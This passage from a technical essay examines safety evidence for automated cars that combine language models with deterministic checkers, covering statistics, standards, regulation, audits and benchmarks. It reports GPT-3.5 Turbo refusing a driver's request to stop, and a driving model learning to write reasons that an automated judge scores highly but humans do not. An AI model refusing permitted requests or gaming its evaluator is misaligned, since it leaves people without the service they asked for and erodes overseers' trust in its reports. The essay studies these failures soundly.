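A checker greatly reduces the evidence needed for the model. Suppose the car may accept an unsafe plan at most once in 10⁸ hours, and the checker misses 1 in 10,000 unsafe plans. The model may then propose an unsafe plan at most once in 10,000 hours, and three days of driving by the fleet is enough to demonstrate that rate.

Engineers also have to show that the checker accepts no more than one in 10,000 unsafe plans. By the rule of three, it would have to reject 30,000 unsafe plans without accepting one. If engineers waited for the model to produce these plans at its permitted rate of one per 10,000 hours, they would wait 300 million hours, as long as it would take to test the model and checker together. Using a checker saves testing time only if they can prove that it works or test it on unsafe plans they create themselves. These plans have to resemble the model's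 real mistakes, including those that share a cause with the checker's own errors, because even a small share of such mistakes accounts for most of the unsafe plans the checker accepts.

If the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a plan that leads to a collision, the model could be wrong all the time without the car hitting anything, but the car would hardly move. When the checker rejects a plan and no alternative is ready, the car brakes, which carries its own risk. As an invented example, if the car brakes hard needlessly once an hour, and 1 in 100,000 of these stops causes a rear-end crash with injuries, the crash rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, a thousand times the target. Meeting the target would require no more than one such stop per 1,000 hours, so even with a sound checker, the model has to be right nearly all the time. Showing that rate takes only 3,000 hours without a needless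 stop.

The checker can't catch mistakes that its rules don't cover, such as passing a queue of vehicles when the oncoming lane is clear, so the evidence that these mistakes are rare has to come from the model.

Rejected plans are also useful for monitoring. If the fleet's checkers reject one plan per 100 hours, engineers receive about 100 examples a day. If a change in the model or the roads doubled that number, engineers would notice the increase within a day or two, long before any effect appeared in crash statistics.

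### Choosing the scenes to test

Scenario tests give more information per hour than ordinary driving because engineers can choose difficult scenes. A car might encounter only once a month a queue that looks like a delivery stop, but a simulator can produce hundreds of variations of that scene overnight.

The language-model layer has to be tested in a closed loop, where the car's actions affect what happens next. Many developers first compare a model's path with the one a human driver took in a recording. NVIDIA points out that if the car changes lanes in such a test, a vehicle beside it may continue along its recorded path instead of reacting. Leiphone reports that Alpamayo 2 Edge had an error of 0.52 m over five seconds on 1,392 recorded samples, but this figure uses the closest of six predicted paths, and a car can follow only one. The model's closed-loop result, an average of about 15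 km between at-fault accidents or departures from the road, is better evidence.

Even if the model had made no errors in that test, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.34% per scenario. This figure comes from the rule of three, with each of the 875 scenarios counted once because three runs of the same scene are not independent. To turn it into a rate per hour, engineers need to know how often each kind of scene occurs. For example, a car that meets two stopped trucks an hour and misjudges 1% of them makes a mistake every 50 hours on average. Showing that the error rate is no higher than 1% takes about 300 truck scenes without an error.

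A supplier's own tests aren't enough evidence for a particular car. The model card for NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* calls for additional testing of individual units and the whole system, using data specific to the intended use.

### Thirty spoken commands

Sometimes a small test is enough to expose a problem. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, examined Talk2Drive, an open-source project by Cui and colleagues that turns a driver's speech into vehicle commands. The researchers came from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover. Talk2Drive works in three steps:

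1. A speech recognition program, Whisper, transcribes what the driver says.
2. A language model reads the text, together with a prompt for the driving situation, and selects a script.
3. The software runs the script, which operates the vehicle.

The team spoke 30 commands into a laptop microphone, ten each for highways, intersections and parking, and repeated them with four models. They compared each model's choices with those of a simple program that looks for keywords.

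| Model | Agreement with keyword program | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57% | 1.8 s | 4.6 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 70% | 3.1 s | 4.5 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 3.7 s | 5.2 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 63% | 17.5 s (model only) | 105 s |

Gemini itself accounted for 103 seconds of its longest delay, which totaled 105 seconds. At 15 m/s, the car would have driven nearly 1.6 km in that time. Even the fastest model's longest delay, 4.6 seconds, would have been too long for the truck example, in which the car reaches the truck after four seconds.

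When the driver said "Stop here please," GPT-3.5 Turbo replied, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." A parser would reject this reply, but if the software then kept the lane by default, as Pal's does, the car would not stop. A request to stop should therefore go straight to the deterministic layer, through a button or a keyword; the keyword program handled this command correctly.

Speech recognition caused other errors. For "Slow down and move to the right lane," Whisper once produced no text, and Claude Opus 4.5 still chose a left lane change. In another run, "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" became "you", and Gemini chose to stop. That was the right action, but the model can't have based it on the driver's words. Conventional code could catch the first case by rejecting empty transcripts.

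The agreement figures are poor evidence of how well the models understood the driver, because matching the keyword program does not make a response correct. For "Please speed up," the program and all four models selected a lane change to the left, and the comparison counted four matches. When GPT-5.2 responded to "The front vehicle is weird" by adjusting speed, the comparison counted a mismatch because the keyword program changed lanes, although adjusting speed may well have been safer.

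Thirty commands are also too few to rank the models. The best model scored 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50 to 85%, and the worst scored 57%, with an interval of about 37 to 75%. In the published examples, three models never refused a command, including to stop, but even if they refused none of the 30 commands, a refusal rate of up to 10% would still be possible. The test does show that such failures can happen, and Feakins and colleagues present it as proof of that rather than as an estimate of how often they happen.

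Newer models have since replaced all four, so the delays are weak evidence about current ones. Alpamayo 2 Edge can write out its reasoning and runs on a car's own computer in under 200 ms, so the paper goes too far in concluding that models that reason step by step are unsuitable for cars. The experience with Gemini is a good reason not to use that model in that setup, and to set a time limit on every reply.

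### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a model that mistakes a queue for a delivery may be working as designed. Three other standards cover more of this problem.

| Standard | What it deals with | Possible evidence in the truck example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards when nothing is broken | Tests with queues, deliveries and scenes that look like both |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Training data with enough queues, and tests with altered or misleading images |
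| UL 4600 | The safety case for an autonomous product | An argument covering the model, checker, sensors and maintenance, with an independent assessment |

According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), ISO 21448 addresses performance limitations and foreseeable misuse. Engineers following the standard find the conditions that trigger dangerous behavior, reduce the risk from known conditions, and argue that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. The last step is the hardest for a model meant to handle unforeseen scenes.

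ISO/PAS 8800 also covers value alignment, which roughly means that an AI system behaves in line with human values and intentions. It suggests adversarial testing, robustness testing, an ethical framework, a specification of values, and reward modeling, which trains a model toward preferred behavior. Feakins and colleagues point out that the standard covers the subject in only a few short sections. For a language model, a specification of values is often a prompt that tells the model how to behave. Feakins and colleagues cite Bloomfield and Rushby, two researchers in software dependability, who liken that to a fox guarding the henhouse.

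UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case must address and calls for the manufacturer to keep the case up to date with measurements from the road. It doesn't set a pass mark for driving. This approach suits a new technology, but two companies could satisfy the standard with arguments of very different strength, so much depends on the assessor.

Feakins and colleagues built part of a safety case. They tried to show that neither a refused or misinterpreted request nor a slow response from the model would make the car steer too late. To address refusals and misinterpretations, they considered how to select the model, evaluate it and put guardrails around it. To address slow responses, they considered computing hardware, the choice of model and continuous testing. They could not complete either argument, because their test contradicted the claim about response time and they found no settled way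 to build a monitor for misaligned replies. Finding such gaps while preparing a safety case is useful to a manufacturer because the car is not yet on the road.

### A model that someone else trains and updates

A carmaker that trains its own pedestrian detector can choose the data, record each decision and add examples when tests reveal a weakness. If it buys a general-purpose language model, it may have no access to the training data and no control over the training. Feakins and colleagues call the supplier's part "upstream" and the carmaker's part "downstream". The carmaker has to show that the whole vehicle is safe, but only the supplier has some of the evidence, if that evidence exists at all.

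Fine-tuning the model on driving data restores some control but can have side effects. In work from 2023, fine-tuning on apparently harmless data weakened a language model's safety training. A carmaker that fine-tunes a model to recognize queues therefore has to repeat its other tests.

Bensalem and colleagues point out that after any change of model, engineers must estimate its failure probabilities again from new runs. If the fleet of 1,000 cars receives a new model every month, each version drives only 300,000 hours, so on-road data alone cannot show that its failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour. Evidence from the old version may help if the change is small, but nobody has a reliable way to tell how much a small change in a model's parameters will alter its driving.

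A carmaker needs the right to keep a fixed version of the model, which is easier when the model runs in the car than when it runs on a supplier's servers. Before each update, engineers can replay every scene in which an earlier version failed, and run the new version in ordinary traffic without acting on its proposals. They don't have to repeat any of this for the deterministic layer, which is one of the strongest practical reasons for separating the two layers.

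Regulators face the same problem. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) warns that software updates change a vehicle's behavior in ways that periodic certification cannot track.

### The UN regulation

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, a UN Regulation and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. The UN Regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026, and late January 2027 was the earliest realistic date. According to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on July 28. It counts as adopted after six months unless enough countries object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that both texts would take effect in about a month.

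A manufacturer must show that its automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. UN News lists the evidence:

- an audited safety management system that covers the system's whole life
- results from simulation, test tracks and real roads
- proof that the simulators and other test environments are credible
- monitoring and reports after release
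- a device in each vehicle that records safety-relevant data

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), from a website that tracks vehicle rules, also includes a comprehensive safety case in its summary of the Global Technical Regulation. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft relied on this approach instead of a single performance threshold. This approach therefore doesn't exclude a language model, but a manufacturer can't gain approval just by passing one fixed driving test.

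How strict the rules are will depend on what evidence authorities accept as sufficient. An amendment proposed in June, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulator. Those limits matter for a vision-language model because it might respond differently to a rendered truck than to a real one. Guidance on interpreting the rules was still in draft and due for discussion in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

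Countries also differ in when they ask for evidence. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) explains that authorities under the 1958 UN agreement examine a vehicle before it goes on sale and recognize each other's approvals. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator relies more on reports after sale. These reports may be the better source of evidence on a language model's rare mistakes, since no test before sale can last 300 million hours, but they come only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

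### Whether a written reason is evidence

A model's written reasons for its maneuvers are appealing as evidence for a safety case because they are much easier to review than billions of parameters. If the model writes "passing because the driver is unloading boxes", a reviewer can compare the sentence with the camera images.

NVIDIA automates this review with AlpaJudge, a model that scores written reasons. NVIDIA describes it as calibrated to human judgments and uses it both to evaluate its driving models and to reward them during training. Leiphone explains that it has two versions. One compares the model's reason with a reference text and receives no images, so it can't tell whether either text fits the scene. The other receives images from two front cameras, the car's past and future maneuvers, and the written reason. It scores five things:

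- whether the reason matches the car's action
- whether the action is safe
- whether the images support the reason
- whether the reason includes the important factors
- whether cause and effect are consistent

The first two make up 60% of the score. This version requires data on what the car did next, so it works only after the fact and can't monitor a moving car.

Training results show why the calibration matters. When NVIDIA trained a model with AlpaJudge's scores as the reward, an automated score rose by 10.2% and human ratings rose by 11.4%. With a baseline reward, the automated score rose by 13.4%, but human ratings rose by only 1.8%. A model can evidently learn to write reasons that an automated judge prefers and people don't. A safety case that relies on such scores therefore also needs regular human ratings, preferably of scenes not used in training.

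A high AlpaJudge score still doesn't show what caused the action. Suppose the model has learned to pass any vehicle with flashing hazard lights, and then writes that the driver is unloading. If there are boxes on the pavement, the stated reason fits the images, the action and common sense, so nothing would justify a low score. But the model would also pass a truck that had its hazard lights on while waiting in a queue.

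To test whether a model's stated reason influences its action, researchers have to change the reason and see whether the action changes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a method that replaces the model's reason with one for a different maneuver, then measures how probable the model's original path is with each reason. If "passing the parked truck" and "waiting behind the queue" make the same path equally probable, the reason had little influence on it. During training, the method rewards models when their path depends on their own reason. This could make the written reasons more faithful, but a model that follows its stated reason can still drive into the oncoming lane if that reason is wrong.

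Right answers don't guarantee good reasoning. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a test of 13 models, the driving model Orion answered 57% of questions correctly, above the average of 53%, but its reasoning score was the lowest, at 0.19 against an average of 0.91.

Written reasons are more useful for finding mistakes. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) samples six reasons from the same model for the same scene and looks for scenes where they contradict each other. If three describe a parked truck and three a queue, at least three are wrong, and engineers know which scene to examine without labeling it first. Agreement proves much less, because a model that consistently misreads a scene may repeat the same mistake six times. Similarly, the runtime monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* compares each reason with the path and can reveal a mistake when they disagree, but their agreement proves much less.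 Alpamayo 2 Edge may write no reason in scenes it treats as routine, which leaves such methods with nothing to compare.

### Contracts with probabilities

Bensalem and colleagues propose a way to combine evidence about layers that engineers can't verify by the same methods. Each layer gets a contract: if its assumptions hold, it delivers a stated guarantee with at least a certain probability. They argue that a system built around a language model needs three such layers, because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. Applied to the truck, the contracts would look like this:

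| Layer | Information available | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request and the rules | The plan does what the passenger asked and breaks no rule |
| Operational | The current scene | The car is within its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for |
| Functional | The car's motion, moment by moment | The car hits nothing and stops if a limit is broken |

Each guarantee supplies the assumption of the layer below. If p_U, p_O and p_F are the probabilities that the three guarantees hold, then

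`P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2`

Three layers that each succeed on 99.9% of trips therefore all succeed together on at least 99.7%. The formula doesn't require the layers to fail independently. With more data, engineers can calculate the exact value by multiplying p_U by the probability that the operational guarantee holds when the user guarantee does, and then by the probability that the functional guarantee holds when both others do.

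The formulas are sound, but they don't make the probabilities easier to obtain. Under the first formula, limiting failures to 1 trip in 100 million means each layer can fail only about once in 300 million trips. By the rule of three, showing that would take 900 million trips without a failure in any layer. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that even estimating the probabilities is an open problem, because each step of a language model's work depends on the steps before it, while standard statistical methods assume independent samples. They also note that an error of four percentage points in one of the multiplied probabilities passes directly into the result.

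The paper's definition of "safe" also fits this kind of vehicle poorly. It requires all three guarantees to hold, so a bad plan from the model counts as a failure even if the checker rejects it and the car stops. If the user layer lets a bad plan through on 1 trip in 1,000 and the other layers are perfect, the formula gives 99.9%, although the car never hits anything. According to the paper, strengthening one layer can't make up for a gap in another, but a checker's main purpose is to make up for the model's mistakes. The paper's definition is right for errors that no lower layer can detect, such as passing a queue when the lane is clear.

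The choice of definition reverses the effect of shared errors. If all three guarantees must hold, it is better for layers to fail on the same trips, because fewer trips are then affected. Bensalem and colleagues therefore treat correlated failures as a reason a bound may be too pessimistic. But if a checker is supposed to catch the model's mistakes, the worst case is that both fail together. An engineer who applied the paper's view of correlation to collisions would greatly overestimate the car's safety.

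The claim that three layers are necessary is also open to doubt, because a single checker that runs at every control step could have the passenger's request, the scene and the car's motion together. The paper replies that such a checker would contain the three stages internally, which makes the claim hard to refute but gives little guidance on how to build the software. The paper's example is a service robot that visits rooms in a care home, and the proposal is limited to systems with enough time to complete the checks before acting. The paper reports no experiments on a vehicle.

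The paper also describes a "robust" contract, which would be valuable if it worked. In an ordinary contract, a broken assumption cancels the guarantee, but in a robust one, a small violation would weaken it only a little. This is practical for a braking rule, where engineers can calculate the effect of a 10 cm sensor error. For a language model, they would need a measure of how far apart two plans are in meaning, which doesn't yet exist. Comparing the wording isn't enough, because "pass the truck" and "don't pass the truck" differ by a single word but mean opposite things.

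## What prototypes showed when they were tested

In November 2026, Pal audited Patronus, the design in which NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 chooses among paths that a deterministic planner has screened. The audit combined a code review with recordings of 36 episodes in the CARLA simulator, totaling 39,207 control steps. Pal looked for places where the software departed from its design, so the audit describes failures that a benchmark score would not show.

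| Recorded in the audit | Result |
|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 32.7 minutes |
| Average speed | 3.1 m/s |
| Steps with the car standing still | 48.9% |
| Steps with the default option, keeping the lane | 90.8% |
| Steps with an emergency stop | 6.5% |
| Steps with a nudge to the left or right | 2.7% |
| Steps spent waiting for an escape plan | 22.9% |
| Deadlocks in which the car carried out an escape plan | 3 of 8 |
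| Emergency requests that reached the veto | 0 |
| Episodes with a collision | 4 |

The shares overlap because the software records a chosen path even while the car is standing still. Waiting for escape plans took about 7.5 minutes, or nearly a minute per deadlock.

Keeping the lane is usually the right choice on a clear street, so doing it 91% of the time isn't necessarily a fault. But that figure includes times when the car kept its lane by default because the software couldn't use the model's answer, so it doesn't show how often the model chose to keep the lane.

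### Where the model's requests went

Some answers were unusable because the model never received the list of paths it was supposed to choose from. Pal's software put that list at the end of the prompt and cut off everything after 1,200 characters. In demanding scenes, it also put a log of the last ten seconds at the start, with one line per flagged road user for every control step. At 20 steps a second, a single road user could add 200 lines, which would fill the prompt even if each line had only six characters. The software was therefore most likely to cut the list in the scenes where the model's judgment mattered most.

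Even when the list of options was complete, the model's reply was not always usable. The software put the list in a field that Alpamayo had learned to read as short navigation commands, so the model often answered in its usual style instead of the requested format. The parser searched for exact keywords and did not recognize "Nudge to the right" as the option `NUDGE_RIGHT`, so the car stayed in its lane although the model had made a valid choice.

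The veto failed for a different reason. Pal meant it to check emergency requests against the car's own measurements:

- It would always approve braking.
- It would approve sudden acceleration only if a road user less than 30 m behind was closing at more than 5 m/s.
- It would approve a swerve only if the lane ahead had less than 3 m of clearance or a pedestrian was within 8 m on the car's path.

The parser ran before the veto and turned requests to brake or swerve into ordinary options from the list. Only requests for emergency acceleration could still reach the veto, and the model made none in the recordings. The absence of vetoes is therefore no evidence that the model's requests were safe. The bypass did limited harm, because a swerve became a path that the planner had already found clear, but it left the veto untested. The E-Gas guidelines for engine control avoid this problem by testing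 shutoff paths in every driving cycle.

Several faults explain why five of the eight deadlocks never produced a usable plan. If the model could not start on an escape request during the control step that issued it, the software lost the request. The software also cut requests to 1,200 characters, which removed the available commands and the required reply format from the much longer escape request. It could accept an answer stored before the request, then give up because that answer contained no escape plan. There was no timeout, so the car could wait forever.

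One kind of escape request could never occur because it required the planner to be stuck for ten seconds, but after eight seconds the planner reset its timer and chose a new random destination. A car stuck behind the delivery truck would therefore have set off for a random destination instead of its passenger's.

These faults lie in the code that connects the model to the planner, and simple tests could have found most of them. For example, engineers could send the parser a known request to swerve and check whether the veto receives it. Pal plans to put the options at the start of the prompt, reject answers older than the request, add a timeout and make the veto check every risky action. The new parser will match replies by meaning instead of exact wording, which should recover more correct answers. That parser will need its own tests, because a lenient one might read "don't nudge to the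 right" as a request to nudge.

### What the audit leaves open

The evidence is mixed on Pal's conclusion that the deterministic layer worked as designed. Emergency braking to avoid a collision triggered four times, for 11 steps in total, and braking for a pedestrian triggered once, for 213 steps. Four episodes still had a collision, and the audit doesn't identify the causes. The code review found that the planner doesn't predict where moving road users will go, and that a faulty width check rules out every lane change. The recordings nevertheless contain five steps of a left lane change, which the review doesn't explain.

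The test was also small. Pal worked alone and tested on one map, in clear weather at noon, with 30 other vehicles and 15 pedestrians. Four collisions in 36 episodes are consistent with a true collision rate of about 3% to 26% per episode. The simulator did not use fixed random seeds, so nobody can replay the episodes exactly.

The results are weak evidence about Alpamayo 1.5 itself. To fit the model and the simulator on one graphics card, Pal compressed the model's parameters to four bits each and gave it one image per camera instead of four. One of those images showed the view behind the car, a view the model had not been trained on.

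The simulator gave the planner the exact position of every object, even pedestrians hidden behind parked trucks. The planner and the model therefore could not both miss the same object, so the audit could not reveal this kind of common-cause failure. The audit also does not show whether Alpamayo improved the driving, because Pal has not yet run the planned comparison with the planner alone.

### Driving with and without the model

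*DualAD* (Wang, Kaufeld and Betz, 2024), an earlier paper, did make that comparison. It gave a language model a text description of the scene and asked it for a speed between 0 and 15 m/s. A conventional planner then drove at the lower of that speed and its own. The table gives scores out of 100 for three planners, without and with the language model, on 55 difficult scenes in the nuPlan simulator.

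| Planner | Other traffic reacts to the car | Other traffic follows its recording |
|---|---|---|
| Simple car-following rule | 34.6 → 40.3 | 50.1 → 49.4 |
| Car-following rule with a path search | 39.8 → 57.3 | 52.4 → 60.3 |
| Frenetix, a more advanced planner | 77.8 → 77.9 | 78.8 → 75.6 |

The model considerably helped the planner that used a path search, but it made almost no difference to Frenetix in reactive traffic and lowered Frenetix's score in recorded traffic. Wang and colleagues suggest that Frenetix already did most of what the model could contribute, or that the scenes were too easy to challenge it.

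The choice of scenes also favors the model. The researchers selected the 55 scenes in which the simple car-following rule had scored worst, so almost any change to that rule had more room to raise the score than to lower it. Since the model could only slow the car, a fixed rule that slowed it near other road users might have achieved part of the gain. A comparison with such a rule would show how much the model's reasoning added.

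Some simulations also failed because the model's output did not have the required format. In ten of the hardest scenes, this happened in 20% of simulations with GLM-4-Flash, the weaker of two models, and in none with GPT-4o. Both models are now long out of date, so these error rates are weak evidence about current models.

The pattern for strong planners has lasted longer. In *RAD-LAD*, from 2026, adding the language model's planner to the rule-based one raised the InterPlan score by only two points. The paper argues that many supposedly hard scenes are geometric, meaning that the car needs to be able to change lanes, not to understand why a lane is blocked. If so, these scores would understate the value of a model that can recognize a queue, but they don't measure how large that value is.

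In *LeAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a neural network drove from simulated cameras and lidar in CARLA. The system used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, only when the car remained stopped for too long. The model then received a description of the scene and chose from a fixed list of actions. The table compares the network alone with the full system.

| Map | Driving score | Route completed | Penalty factor (1 means no violations) |
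|---|---|---|---|
| Town01 | 19.7 → 25.4 | 51% → 65% | 0.42 → 0.41 |
| Town02 | 44.5 → 55.5 | 51% → 79% | 0.88 → 0.65 |
| Town04 | 71.3 → 74.5 | 85% → 89% | 0.84 → 0.84 |

The language model helped the car get farther on every map. In Town02, however, the lower penalty factor means the car committed more serious or more frequent violations, such as collisions or running red lights. The score still rose because the extra distance outweighed the violations. Zhang and colleagues write that the three maps become harder in this order and that the model's benefit grows with difficulty, but the gain was smallest on Town04.

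The comparison also changed two things at once. When the language model took over, the system relaxed some of its safety limits to give the model more freedom at low speed, although it kept basic collision avoidance. A simple rule with the same freedom, such as "after a long wait, try the next lane," might also have got the car moving. The results are good evidence that a stuck car needs some way to get moving again, but weaker evidence that it needs a language model to do so.

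A cleaner test keeps the planner the same and switches only the model. In *DRIFT*, Aghajanzadeh, Wong and colleagues (2026) built a planner that can use either the internal output of a small language model or an imitation of it that takes less compute. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA, the planner averaged 95.97 over three runs with the imitation and 97.03 over three runs with the language model running part of the time. The gain is small compared with the variation between runs. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues describe a 0.7-point lead over a rival planner as mostly within one standard deviation.

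Training the network on language tasks raised the score by about half a point over a version without that training. A carmaker could therefore use the language model only during development, leave it out of the car, and still get part of the benefit. But in tests of SimLingo, another language-based driving model, a version without language drove just as well.

### A small policy ahead of Alpamayo

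In November 2026, the research organization KE:SAI released a driving policy with 68 million parameters, about 150 times fewer than Alpamayo 1.5. According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), it scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator. The policy uses only a front camera, the car's speed and, optionally, points along the intended route. It produces a path without writing any reasoning, and it trains in less than a day on eight graphics processors.

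The result shows that good driving in these scenes doesn't require a 10-billion-parameter model or a written explanation. This weakens the argument for giving such a model control of routine driving. A conventional planner, or a small network with a checker, may handle routine driving better and with far less computation.

The policies differ in much more than reasoning, so KE:SAI's lead over Alpamayo 1 doesn't show that reasoning is useless. KE:SAI trained its policy on about 1,800 hours of public recordings, including about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes, whereas NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of its own data. KE:SAI also designed its training to prevent shortcuts. For example, a network may learn to keep its current speed, since that is usually right in recorded driving, and then brake too late when the car ahead slows. KE:SAI therefore withholds the car's speed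 until the network has learned to interpret the images. The training method or the AlpaSim scenes in the training data could explain the lead.

An average score can also hide the benefit designers want from a language model. Suppose one scene in 100 requires the car to distinguish a queue from a delivery. A model that always gets this right can gain at most one point over a model that never does, and slightly worse steering in the other 99 scenes would cancel the gain.

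Models that use language don't automatically handle unfamiliar scenes well. Fail2Drive, described in KE:SAI's *Talks*, pairs 100 CARLA routes to compare familiar scenes with new ones. It uses 30 objects that the tested policies had not seen before. SimLingo, which uses language, and two policies without language all performed much worse on the new scenes. Some policies had memorized how to avoid particular obstacles and ignored new ones. This is a good argument for a separate layer that uses lidar, which can detect a solid obstacle without having seen that kind of object before.

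AlpaSim scores should also be treated with some caution. The model card for *SIMFORGE D1.5* compares that driving model with two versions of Alpamayo 1.5 on 94 scenes, with one run each. The standard version of Alpamayo averaged 0.65 and a version with faster software averaged 0.72, but the card's developers considered the differences too uncertain to rank the models. In October, the organizers of a public AlpaSim competition corrected an error that had recorded false failures for leaving the driving corridor, and rescored the existing entries. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) names KE:SAI as a co-organizer. KE:SAI therefore knows the simulator well, but so does NVIDIA, whose models KE:SAI beat.

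### Removing other parts

A language model can also write the rules that other software applies. In *REINS* (2026), replacing the model's rules with hand-written ones nearly doubled the collision rate in simulation. Compliance with the rules fell from 99.6% to 93.1% on the highway. This is the strongest result here in favor of language models, but it depends on how much effort went into the hand-written rules. Engineers can also review written rules before a trip, which they can't do with a maneuver that a model chooses in traffic.

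The same experiments show how much the conventional parts of such a system matter. When the researchers replaced the learned model that predicts how traffic will move with the assumption that everyone keeps a constant speed, collisions rose by almost half. *GAPL* (2026) combines a language model's estimate of what each action will do with a simulator's, and removing the simulator did more harm than removing the language model. One measure used in *GAPL* is the distance between the planned path and a reference path. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) shows that this measure can score a car that stays in its lane at a different speed worse than one that swerves off the road. But *GAPL* also measured a reward for driving well, and that fell too when the simulator was removed.

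The evidence for checkers is more consistent. In the simulated highway tests described earlier, the emergency braking in Wang, Jiao and colleagues' system and the strictest check in *SanDRA* each eliminated collisions. However, checkers can also make a car brake hard more often. No comparable test shows a language model eliminating collisions when added to a strong planner.

These tests differ in size and in how the car perceives its surroundings.

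| Test | Simulator | Size | Information about the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal | CARLA | 36 episodes, 33 minutes | Exact positions for the planner, images for the model |
| Wang and colleagues | nuPlan | 55 and 24 scenes of 15 seconds | A list of tracked objects |
| Zhang and colleagues | CARLA | Long routes on three maps | Simulated cameras and lidar |
| Aghajanzadeh and colleagues | CARLA | Three runs of 220 short routes | Simulated sensors |
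| *SIMFORGE D1.5* | AlpaSim | 94 scenes, one run each | Simulated cameras |

Testing with perfect perception can hide a benefit of the language model as well as a danger. Zhang and colleagues found that their car often got stuck because the network had misjudged other vehicles' speeds or planned an imprecise path. The language model helped partly by helping the car recover from such errors, which would occur less often in a test with exact positions. On a real car, better perception might bring the same improvement.

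### Language models in a real car

Tests on full-size vehicles are rare. In Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler's *DrivingBench*, general-purpose language models drive a Toyota Corolla through a cone course by issuing one motion command at a time, while a human supervisor is ready to brake. Walford (2026) reports in *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude* that the course was in a parking lot and the car moved in short lurches.

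| Model | Progress on each attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49%, 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9%, 10%, 45% |
| Grok 4.6 | 8%, 11%, 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6%, 6%, 6% |

GPT-6 Astra needed 5 minutes and 22 seconds to drive about 135 m, an average of 0.4 m/s. It issued 24 commands, or one every 13 seconds. A car at 15 m/s would travel 200 m between such commands, more than three times the distance to the truck. Each model made its attempts in one continuous chat, so it could learn from its earlier mistakes. The ranking is uncertain because there were only 11 attempts in total, though the gap between the first model and the last is large.

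Ramabadran and colleagues gave the models control of the steering, accelerator and brakes, with no separate planner to turn a choice such as "pass left" into a path. The models therefore had to do the geometric work that conventional code does well, and the course had no queues, gestures or unusual signs for them to interpret. In a test of the layered design, conventional code would steer between the cones, and the model would decide what to do when a worker waved the car through a gap.

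## How production vehicles draw the line, and the case against a hard one

Some cars on public roads already use layered designs, but the part that approves each plan is not always hard-coded. In Waymo's robotaxis, it is partly learned. Some companies are developing a single network that handles everything from the sensors to the steering.

### Waymo's learned checker

In December 2025, Waymo described a system with a fast part and a slow part:

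1. A sensor encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data. It outputs a list of objects along with embeddings, which are rows of numbers whose meaning the network learned in training.
2. A vision-language model (VLM), which Waymo trained using Gemini and fine-tuned on its own driving data, processes camera images and adds signals about rare scenes.
3. A "World Decoder" receives both outputs, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car.
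4. A separate validation layer checks the trajectories.

The VLM is only an adviser in this design. Waymo wrote in August 2026 that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness to drive on their own.

A parser can't check embeddings, because code can't tell whether a learned number is appropriate. Waymo therefore has its model output objects, their attributes and the road layout in explicit form alongside the embeddings, partly so that software in the car can check the result. The boundary is between the trajectory and the wheels rather than between the vision-language model and the planner.

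Waymo calls the validation layer a "separate, AI-based safety system." The layer compares each trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques such as reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI." The limits may be fixed, but the judgment of whether a plan will break them is at least partly learned. Such a checker might reject a plan because a pedestrian seems about to step into the road, which no distance formula would detect. But proofs like the one for the braking rule can't cover the learned part, so engineers need statistical evidence for it, such as tests on tens of thousands of unsafe plans.

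Waymo also describes the layer as independent, but its December post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the World Decoder's outputs. The layer therefore seems to get some of its information from the model it checks. Waymo doesn't specify in either post whether the layer also has its own perception software. This matters because a small share of errors with a cause common to the model and the layer can outweigh everything else the layer does.

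### Two stacks in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

NVIDIA's design for the Mercedes-Benz CLA comes closer to a hard line. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the car pairs an end-to-end driving system with a "parallel classical safety stack" that provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. The end-to-end system, to which NVIDIA assigns the "core driving," is a learned model that turns sensor data into a driving plan without hand-written stages in between. It doesn't have to be a language model, but Kani says carmakers can use the Alpamayo models with the same safety stack.

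If the end-to-end model fails to detect the truck, a classical stack with its own perception may still brake for it. But the two stacks will sometimes disagree. If the classical stack can veto any plan it wouldn't have chosen, the car can pass the truck only when conventional code would have, and the learned model adds little. If the classical stack acts only when a collision is near, the car may pass a queue whenever the oncoming lane is clear. Kani doesn't explain how the car settles such disagreements, although much of the car's behavior depends on how it does.

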